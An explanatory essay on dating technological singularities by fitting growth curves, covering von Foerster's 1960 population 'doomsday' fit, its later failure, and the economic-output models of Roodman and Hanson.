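# Dating technological singularities with growth curves, and whether technological transitions will cluster

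## What a singularity date is and which curves produce one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Some forecasters try to date it by fitting an equation to the record of a quantity that has risen for a long time, such as world population, economic output or computing power, and extending the curve forward. With some equations, the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. The best-known such date is Friday 13 November 2026, which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated in 1960 from two thousand years of population figures. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that world population was still finite a month before that date, and it has remained finite since the date passed.

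Many other equations never reach infinity, so forecasters who use them have to get their date some other way. To interpret a singularity date, readers therefore need to know what event the forecaster means and what kind of curve produced the date.

### Meanings of "singularity"

In the mathematical sense used here, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit. The function 1/x has one at zero, because 1 divided by a tenth is 10, by a hundredth is 100, and by a thousandth is 1,000, and the result keeps growing without limit as x shrinks toward zero. When a fitted curve does this at a particular time, that time is its singularity date, usually written t*.

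In discussions of technology, the word was first used more loosely. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalled a conversation about ever faster progress that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark included no equation or date. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism he called the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design an even better one. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the word to Good's mechanism and added that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the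 opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a coming period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

"Singularity" can mean a point where a curve becomes infinite, a runaway improvement of machine intelligence, or a time beyond which prediction fails. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg identifies nine meanings in the literature. He says most discussion is about accelerating change, an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, or a prediction horizon. He also lists "infinite progress", but notes that few people, if any, find it plausible.

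A singularity in one of these senses need not be a singularity in the others. Sandberg describes a case, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine ability rises in a straight line from far below the human level. Observers notice little until it enters the narrow range within which people differ from one another, and it soon passes beyond that range. Superintelligence would then have emerged without any acceleration, let alone an infinity. A forecaster who has found t* for some curve therefore needs a further argument to date an intelligence explosion or a failure of prediction.

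### Discontinuities and fast growth

A technological discontinuity occurs when a technology or a society changes much faster or further than its earlier trend implied. If computing power has doubled every year for thirty years, another doubling this year is a large change but not a discontinuity, because it is exactly on trend.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and longer ones as large. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released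 per weight of explosive. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, although chess programs improved a great deal in that time.

The size of a jump depends on which curve is used for the earlier trend. AI Impacts found that the record tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship made eleven jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 if the trend was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic. Whether the industrial revolution counts as a break in economic history or as part of one long acceleration depends on the same choice. The choice also affects how to classify Good's scenario. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though people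 living through it might find it hard to see the difference.

### Three growth equations

In the equations below, x is the quantity, t is time, and dx/dt is the speed at which x grows. The equations differ only in how that speed depends on x.

**Exponential growth:** dx/dt = rx

If x grows at a speed proportional to its size, dx/dt = rx, its percentage growth rate r never changes. The natural logarithm of x therefore rises by r every year, so x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. At 2% a year, x doubles about every 35 years.

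**Hyperbolic growth:** dx/dt = kx²

Now the percentage rate is kx, so a quantity that has doubled in size also grows at double the rate. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow 1/x instead of x. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by the same amount, k, every year:

1/x = 1/x₀ − kt

Because 1/x falls in a straight line, it must reach zero, which it does at t* = 1/(kx₀). At that time x is infinite. Taking the reciprocal of 1/x gives x = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/k.

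Since kx₀ is the starting growth rate, the time left until t* is one divided by the current growth rate. If growth is currently 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within the 50 years.

**Logistic growth:** dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling. While x is small beside K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K the bracket shrinks to nothing and growth stops. Following 1/x works here too: the gap between 1/x and 1/K shrinks at the constant percentage rate r, so 1/x settles towards 1/K and x towards K. The solution is

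x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the midpoint, the date at which x has reached half its ceiling and is growing fastest.

Of these three curves, only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, because its 1/x reaches zero. For the exponential, 1/x shrinks at a constant percentage rate and never reaches zero. For the logistic, 1/x levels off at 1/K.

All three curves in the table start at a size of 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 5, which slows growth slightly even at the start, so it needs an r of 2.5% to grow at 2% initially.

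| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 1.73 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.02 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.33 |
| 100 | 7.39 | none | 3.76 |
| 200 | 54.60 | none | 4.87 |

After ten years the curves are within 3% of one another, which is less than the margin of error in many historical estimates of population or output. By year 40 the hyperbola is clearly distinct from the others, but the exponential and the logistic still differ by only about 10%, which is why early data cannot determine a ceiling.

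### Growth that is faster than exponential but has no date

A forecaster doesn't have to use the square of x. In the general equation dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), where the square is the case ε = 1, any ε above zero gives a finite t*. By the formula Li and colleagues use, the time left is 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate. If growth is 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away with an ε of 1, 100 years away with an ε of 0.5, and 500 years away with an ε of 0.1. A forecaster who assumes the square has therefore settled much of the answer before looking at any data.

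Growth can outrun every exponential without being hyperbolic. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general condition for a singularity. If the growth from the present size to infinity is divided into small steps, the curve has a singularity exactly when the times taken by the steps add up to a finite total. The equation dx/dt = x log x has no singularity, because it produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially but x is finite on every date. If the logarithm is raised to any power above one, the curve does have a singularity, though it is not a hyperbola. The statement by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* on AI beyond the human level, that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity is therefore true for equations in which x appears as a simple power, but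 not in general.

Among smooth curves, the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, but Ord argues that it becomes much wider when feedback takes time. An AI system that helps to build its successor must go through a round of design, training and testing, and Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If that time has any fixed minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements never add up to infinity. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, computers double in speed after two years, and the faster machines do the next round of research in one year, the next in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. The model produces a date only because the length of a round shrinks towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely in practice. In Li and colleagues' model of AI research,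 any fixed delay before improvements come into use also removes the singularity. Growth can still be explosive under these conditions, but it has no t*.

### What the dates stand for

Hardly anyone who calculates a t* expects a quantity to become infinite on that date, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. He treats t* as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output share a critical date of 2052 ± 10 years, which they interpreted as an abrupt transition to a new regime. They also noted that the growth rate of world population had peaked in 1970, about eighty years before the predicted date, and concluded that the transition was probably already under way. On this reading, if the fit is right, the trend must end by t* and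 may end decades earlier. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to make such growth level off into an S-curve long before the singularity.

The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg quotes, reject equations in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or starts from nothing at a finite date in the past. Among the simple power equations, only the exponential avoids both. Sandberg replies that a rough model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take them to mark the limits of the theory. This seems a sound defence of using the hyperbola to describe the past, but it gives less support to the singularity date, which falls in the period where everyone agrees the curve stops working.

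An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so a forecaster who uses one must choose a threshold to call the singularity. Kurzweil accepts that growth rates "remain finite", but speaks of a "knee of the curve" after which growth turns explosive. An exponential grows by the same percentage everywhere, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph, so the knee can't supply a date. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date of 2045 comes from projecting computing power. He projects that in the early 2030s the computing power produced each year will roughly equal that of all living human brains, and that by the mid-2040s it will be a billion times greater. Kurzweil chooses the later date because he thinks the earlier one does not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why not, and the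 choice moves the singularity by more than a decade. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil keeps the year 2045 but attaches it to a different event, the linking of brains to AI and a millionfold gain in intelligence.

The choice of threshold changes the date much more for an exponential than for a hyperbola. The exponential in the table passes a size of 1,000 in year 345 and a million in year 691. The hyperbola passes 1,000 18 days before t* and a million about 26 minutes before t*.

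The natural date on a logistic curve is the midpoint, when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg's list also includes this meaning, which can put the singularity in the past. For example, David LePoire's logistic fit to the history of physics, which Sandberg cites, has its midpoint in 1925. A forecaster can also use a logistic curve to date a threshold, if the threshold is below the curve's ceiling.

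Anyone making or checking such a forecast therefore has to name the event before fitting a curve, because an infinity, a threshold and a midpoint are different things to predict. They then need to choose a series that plausibly bears on that event, such as population, output, a list of milestones or some measure of AI ability, before they can fit a curve and read off a date. The date needs testing against other curves, other starting years and data held back from the fit. If the date holds up under these tests, they still have to ask whether to expect one break or several close together, and how the answer compares with forecasts made without growth curves.

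## Fitting a hyperbola to world population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their 1960 calculation includes each step of a growth-curve forecast: a hypothesis about growth, a historical series, a fitted equation and a date. That date has passed, so readers can compare the forecast with the outcome.

### The 1960 fit

The calculation starts from an imaginary population with unlimited food and no hazards. Its members have offspring at a fixed rate and live for a fixed average time, so the population grows exponentially. Demographers usually allow for crowding by using a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, while animals that cannot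 cooperate compete for limited supplies. A large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster.

They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with some power of the population, N:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/p)

This is the general equation from the previous section, with 1/p in place of ε. The solution is

N = C/(t* − t)^p

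Fitting the curve means estimating the singularity date t*, the scale C and the exponent p from the data. When p = 1, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the late 1950s, and discarded any that they suspected of merely repeating another. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the curve that makes the squared gaps between curve and data add up to the smallest total. The result was

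N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a stated error of 5.5 years on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The exponent is the more impressive number, because nobody had set it to 1 in advance. Given a free choice of power, the data put growth almost exactly in proportion to the square of population.

The decimal .87 points to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the choice of day "was a joke" (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Cohen also pointed to the stated error of 5.5 years, which allows any date from spring 2021 to spring 2032. On a literal reading the window is still open, but even if the singularity came at the end of it, the curve would require more than 30 billion people by now. The error reflects the scatter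 of the estimates around the curve, but not the possibility that population would stop following it.

Two thousand years of data also constrain the date less than one might expect. Moving t* from 2027 to 2047 lengthens the time left until t* by 2% for a population estimate from the year 1000, but by 26% for one from 1950. Nearly all the information about t* therefore comes from the last few generations. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own fitted date of 2026 rather than an observed outcome, so the exercise can only show that the fitted date was settling down. They also ran the curve backwards for fun, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

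### Why growth might follow the square of population

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a more explicit reason than communication for growth to speed up, in a model that Johansen and Sornette set out in their paper. Kremer noted that through almost all of history better technology had led mainly to more people and hardly to more output per person, so his model holds output per person at the subsistence level. Total output is proportional to (AN)^(1−α), where A is technology, N is population and α is between 0 and 1. If technology is unchanged, doubling the population less than doubles output.

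If output per person is fixed, N must be proportional to (AN)^(1−α), and rearranging gives N^α proportional to A^(1−α). Technology alone then determines how many people can live, and a 1% improvement in it supports about (1−α)/α per cent more of them. The last assumption is that a larger population has more people with good ideas, and that new ideas build on old ones, so technology grows at a percentage rate bN. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to N as well:

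dN/dt = ((1 − α)/α)bN²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth.

Kremer checked the equation against population estimates reaching back to one million BCE and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The 1960 fit had already found largely the same regularity, so this result does little to show that technology is the cause. A comparison of four regions, Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, is better evidence. While they had no contact with one another, technology advanced faster in the regions with more people, as the model implies. But four is a small number of cases, and the regions differed in much besides population.

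The feedback can also involve more than one quantity. Johansen and Sornette considered a model in which research depends on existing knowledge raised to a power θ and on capital raised to a power β. If capital is fixed, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time only if θ is greater than 1. If capital grows too, θ + β > 1 is enough, so two feedbacks that are each too weak to produce a singularity can produce one together.

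The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used a similar pair of equations. In one, the achievements of civilisation, such as knowledge and infrastructure, raise the growth rate of population. In the other, population raises the growth rate of those achievements. Combining them gives

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

which is the logistic equation with its minus sign changed to a plus. While N is small the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once N is large the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. This has the advantage of explaining why a hyperbola might fit recent centuries and fail for prehistory.

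In Kremer's model, hyperbolic population growth depends on people turning extra output into extra children. If people have fewer children as they get richer, technology can keep improving while population growth slows, and the gains raise output per person.

### What happened after 1960

The curve fit later data well at first. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner repeated the calculation with figures for 1972, when the population was 3.73 billion and, by his estimate, growing about 1.9% a year. A hyperbola growing at that rate reaches infinity in 54 years, which gives 2026 again. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists later articles on the equation, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

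The table compares the 1960 formula, evaluated at the middle of each year, with the dates Johansen and Sornette give for world population reaching each billion and the World Bank figure for 2023 that Yakovenko uses.

| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 curve (billions) | Population relative to curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 | 18% above |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.89 | 6% above |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.81 | 7% above |
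| 1974 | 4 | 3.56 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.72 | 6% above |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.76 | 11% below |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 53.8 | 85% below |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993. The curve overtook the real population at about that time, assuming linear growth between the 1987 and 1999 figures.

The growth rate had departed from the hyperbolic pattern much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, when the curve required only 1.7%. The curve required 2.1% by 1980 and 3% by 1993, while actual growth was slowing. Population had risen above the curve by the mid-1970s, which hid the change for about two decades. It is therefore better to check a hyperbolic forecast against the growth rate before the total, because hyperbolic growth has ended once the growth rate stops rising.

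In the same figures, t* moves later after that. Population grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, and dividing one by that rate puts the singularity in 2016. The average fell to 1.7% for 1974 to 1987, which moves the singularity to 2039, and to 1.5% for 1987 to 1999, which moves it to 2059. A constant growth rate delays t* by one year every year, and a falling rate delays it by more.

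Growth slowed because people had fewer children. MacEachern, cited in Pedersen's *Alle skulle dø i november 2026* (2026), puts the average number of births per woman in 2026 at slightly under half the 1960 figure. Pedersen links the fall to industrialisation and rising prosperity and places it in the 1990s, but the peak in the growth rate suggests that it began to affect growth well before then.

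### Refits with later data

Johansen and Sornette published their fits in 2001, after world population had fallen behind the 1960 curve. They used UN population figures from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and six stock market indices, the longest of which was the Dow Jones, extended back to 1790. For output and share prices, they fitted the power law to the logarithm to limit the effect of inflation, so the fitted quantities grow far faster than a hyperbola. The similar dates for population and the economy therefore come from different kinds of curve.

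The population data did not determine a date well. Johansen and Sornette could fix t* at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and get a passable straight line each time on a graph of the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left. When they let the fit choose, it chose 2078, with an exponent of 1.9 instead of about 1. To narrow the range they added an oscillation:

N = A + (t* − t)^(−z) × [B + D cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

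The cosine makes population swing above and below the main curve. The swings get shorter as t* approaches because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left. With the fitted ω of 6.3, each swing lasts about 37% as long as the one before. Johansen and Sornette had found similar patterns in share prices before crashes and in materials about to break. Adding the oscillation reduced the typical misfit from 0.111 to 0.030 and gave a best-fit date of 2056.

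The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the formula has seven adjustable numbers and the series had 18 points. Johansen and Sornette also acknowledged that the estimates for past centuries come from statistical models, so the data may contain patterns that were absent from the real population.

To check the result, they repeated the fit on shortened versions of the series. Removing early points hardly changed the date of the singularity, but removing late ones made it earlier. The date was 2034 with data ending in 1970, 2043 with data ending in 1980 or 1990, 2056 with data to 1998, and 2062 with data to October 1999, when world population reached six billion. They treated the 2034 result as an outlier and summarised the other seven fits as 2052 ± 10. But these results look more like a date that moves later as data are added than like scatter around a fixed one. The singularity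 was 64 years away in the fit ending in 1970 and 62 years away in the fit ending in 1999. Fitting a curve that must have a singularity will produce this pattern when growth has stopped accelerating.

The economic series provide only modest support. The best fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053, very near the population date. A second solution fit almost exactly as well and gave 2046, and the five solutions that met Johansen and Sornette's conditions ranged from 2007 to 2067.

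Yakovenko used population alone, with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and plotted 1/N, where N is population. This falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years. It then grew somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, and the curve for this long first period has its singularity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and the new line puts the singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and found that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000.

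The hyperbola thus describes about three centuries, and the close match between 2030 and the 1960 date comes from those centuries alone. This short range also casts doubt on the claim about Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's figures, someone extending the trend just before 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because the change that produced the later date had not yet happened. Yakovenko also misreads Johansen and Sornette. The argument for a plain hyperbola uses exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which Yakovenko quotes as their population results, but those exponents are for a world stock index.

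After 2000 the points for 1/N bend away from the line and stay above zero. Yakovenko therefore replaces the hyperbola with

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

Far from t*, this is almost the same as C/(t* − t). Near t*, the added τ² keeps the denominator above zero, so population reaches a maximum of C/τ instead of infinity. The best fit has a τ of 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Yakovenko expects a peak because the timescale of hyperbolic growth shrinks in proportion to the time left, but the timescale of real population growth cannot become much shorter than a human life. The shortest timescale on the fitted curve is 64 years, which is consistent with this argument, but the argument did not predict τ, which came from the fit.

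The formula also forces population to peak at t* and makes the decline a mirror image of the rise. Other ways of removing the infinity would give different forecasts. The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a curve on which the yearly increase in population peaks at t*, while population itself levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase peaked around 2000, whereas the straight line of 1/N puts t* at 2030. That is a fair objection to Kapitza's formula, but it does not rule out many other curves that follow the hyperbola until 2000 and then diverge from it.

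The UN expects population to peak later and higher, at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. According to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), population is already around 8.3 billion on the UN's figures. That is slightly more than Yakovenko's maximum, but it does not settle the matter, since Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run a little lower. The next few years should settle it, because on Yakovenko's curve growth should have slowed to about 0.3% a year by late 2026 and should stop in 2030.

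Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier, and that a peak around 2030 roughly agrees with some low scenarios. The UN's central projection still seems the safer guide, because Yakovenko's equation doesn't include age structure. A population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after families become small, since so many people are still reaching childbearing age.

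### Was it a forecast of the end of a trend?

As the date approached, *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran Javier Birchenall's assessment, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall described the model's failure but also credited its originality and early successes. In *Newsweek*, Cohen said the model failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

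Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thinks such assessments miss its irony. In Rocha's account, von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. The paper showed where the trend led to argue that people should do something about it, and that a complex system will regulate itself in ways that past data cannot reveal.

There is good evidence that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. TIME reported this in 1960, and the paper ends with a proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Cohen's criticism therefore applies to the equation but not to the whole paper, since the proposed cut in births almost exactly matches the fall that later took place. MacEachern thinks the theatrical date succeeded in drawing attention to high birth rates.

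It is harder to credit the paper with predicting that the trend would end. Population cannot become infinite, so the trend had to end before t*, and no observation could have counted against the prediction. It would have come true whether growth stopped in 1961 or in 2020, and whether the cause was famine, war, contraception or a change in what people wanted. To be testable, the prediction would have had to include when the trend would end, what would end it, or how population would grow in the meantime.

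The paper gave no date for the end of the trend other than the singularity itself. The growth rate peaked ten years after publication and 57 years before t*, so knowing t* would have been little help in timing the change. The paper was more specific about the cause. Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep feeding people for at least three more generations, and DeGeurin judges that they were broadly right. They also thought population control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children as possible measures. A large fall in births that came with prosperity and without such measures would count against that view, and Pedersen explains the fall this way. Rocha's broader reading counts any social, biological or ecological limit as control. It avoids this objection, but only because it includes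 every way growth could have ended.

The clearest test of the curve is to compare its forecasts with those of a simple exponential. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 had started from the actual population of 3 billion and assumed constant growth of 1.5%, the rate the curve gave for that year. This exponential reaches 4.5 billion in 1987, when the true figure was 5 billion and the hyperbola gave 4.7 billion. By 1999 the two forecasts were about equally wrong, in opposite directions. For 2023 the exponential gives 7.7 billion and the hyperbola 54 billion, against an actual 8.06 billion. The 1960 curve differed from ordinary extrapolation in assuming that the growth rate would keep rising, and over the full period a forecaster would have done much better without that assumption. If population being on target in 1975 or ahead of schedule in 1987 counts as support for the curve, the later data must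 count against it.

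## Fitting economic output with random growth paths and growth modes

World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve when families became smaller, but the growth of economic output has slowed much less. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. Some forecasters therefore model output instead of population. David Roodman models it as a single accelerating process with random shocks. Robin Hanson instead fits a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before.

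### Roodman's random histories

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. These rise from $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices (four million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion. Roodman preferred output to population because it seemed a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

The technical paper behind the essay, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the general growth equation with a free exponent and adds two terms:

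dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B))dW

Y is output. B has the same role as ε did earlier, so any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic. The term with δ allows for a constant rate of gain or loss, such as depreciation. In the last term, dW is the next step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square root partly because it keeps the equation solvable.

In this model, a shock changes Y, and Y determines later growth, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In ordinary curve fitting, a gap between a data point and the curve has no effect on later points. The equation also handles data points that are unevenly spaced in time, which matters because the first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

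For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, the equation gives a probability distribution for each data point based on the one before it. Roodman chose the values that made the actual series most probable. The estimate of B was 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. On the 1960 population curve, a doubling of population roughly doubled the growth rate.

Roodman then ran the fitted equation forward thousands of times to generate alternative histories. Starting from 10,000 BCE, output in the median history becomes infinite in 1527. In one early batch of twenty, output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one history and was still finite in 5000 CE in others. Starting from 2019, the median year is 2047. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance that output never becomes infinite is only about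 1 in 10⁶⁹. The same model gives an even chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043, according to Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

Roodman gives the 2047 date a 95% range of ±16 years. Like the stated error on the 1960 date, this range assumes that the equation is right. It covers the uncertainty in estimating the median from the data, but not the spread of individual histories around that median.

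The median moves when Roodman changes the data:

| Data | Estimate of B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly points after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
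| Preferred, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Ending in 2000, with the economist Brad De Long's output figures | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The choice of final year matters more than large errors in the ancient figures. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the projected date of infinite output 16 years later, so it was 31 years after the end of the data in the first fit and 28 years after in the second. Johansen and Sornette's dates, based on population, moved later in the same way.

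The reason is that Roodman's simulations start from the actual size of the world economy in 2019 but not from its actual growth rate. Leaving the shocks aside, a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 28 years must already be growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. An economy that doubles in 19 years grows by about 3.7% a year, and starting from that rate, the same formula gives 50 years and a date near 2069. The 2047 median therefore requires the growth rate to jump by three quarters almost at once.

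### Backtests and the meaning of the infinity

To test whether the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated this with data up to 1820 and then up to 1870, and the next observation was above the 90th percentile each time. The four observations since 1990 were all low in their predicted ranges. If the model were right, the 14 observations tested this way would be spread evenly across their predicted ranges. A run of high values followed by a run of low ones means that growth first sped up more than the model predicts and then did not keep accelerating.

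This is a more demanding test than the close fit to the whole series, which was judged on the same data used to produce it. In that fit, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, since the equation leaves out the time new inventions take to spread, changes in how much people invest as circumstances change, and limits on energy and natural resources. In a related simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that nature slowly replenishes and production uses up. The economy accelerated much as before, then exhausted the resources and collapsed.

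Roodman concludes from this that the world economy is unstable and could either boom, most likely because of AI, or crash. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from the equations, but it no longer includes a date, so a resource collapse or an AI boom need not come near 2047.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses De Long's output series with newer population estimates for prehistory, for a total of 54 data points reaching back to two million BCE. Each growth mode is an exponential with its own starting size and doubling time. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of the modes, so a fast mode can begin as a tiny part of a slow economy and go unnoticed for a long time, until it outgrows the other modes and largely determines the overall growth rate.

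Hanson fitted the sizes and doubling times of the modes by least squares to the logarithm of output. A model with four growth modes had an average error of 1.8%. The best simple hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious historical era and seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a second way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

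C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. The larger a is, the sharper the transition. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Three modes were now enough for an error of 1.7%, with the same number of adjustable values as before.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest mode from | Doubling time, adjustable transitions | Largest mode from |
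|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson rounded the doubling times to 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. By these figures, the economy grew some 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming.

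Hanson forecasts the speed of the next mode by assuming that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. The article says that an economy which now doubles about every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The shorter times follow only from the second fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. In the original paper, the second fit gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives anything from about three weeks to four years, because it splits the jump from farming to industry into a 15-fold step and a 4-fold step. The two fits match the past almost equally well, so the historical data give no basis for choosing between them.

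Hanson estimates when the next growth mode will begin by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming took over, the farming economy doubled about seven times, and the industrial economy had doubled ten times when the article appeared. By that standard, the next mode is overdue. Hanson also makes a longer comparison with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. This puts the next transition around 2075. In the original paper, different ways of counting doublings give dates from 1963 to 2162.

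All this rests on two jumps between economies. Brain growth adds a third only if brain size is comparable to economic output, and Hanson says this isn't obvious. Two jumps are too few to show that jumps have a typical size, let alone that another will follow. The count of doublings is even weaker evidence, since the industrial era has already gone through more doublings than either of the eras used to predict its length.

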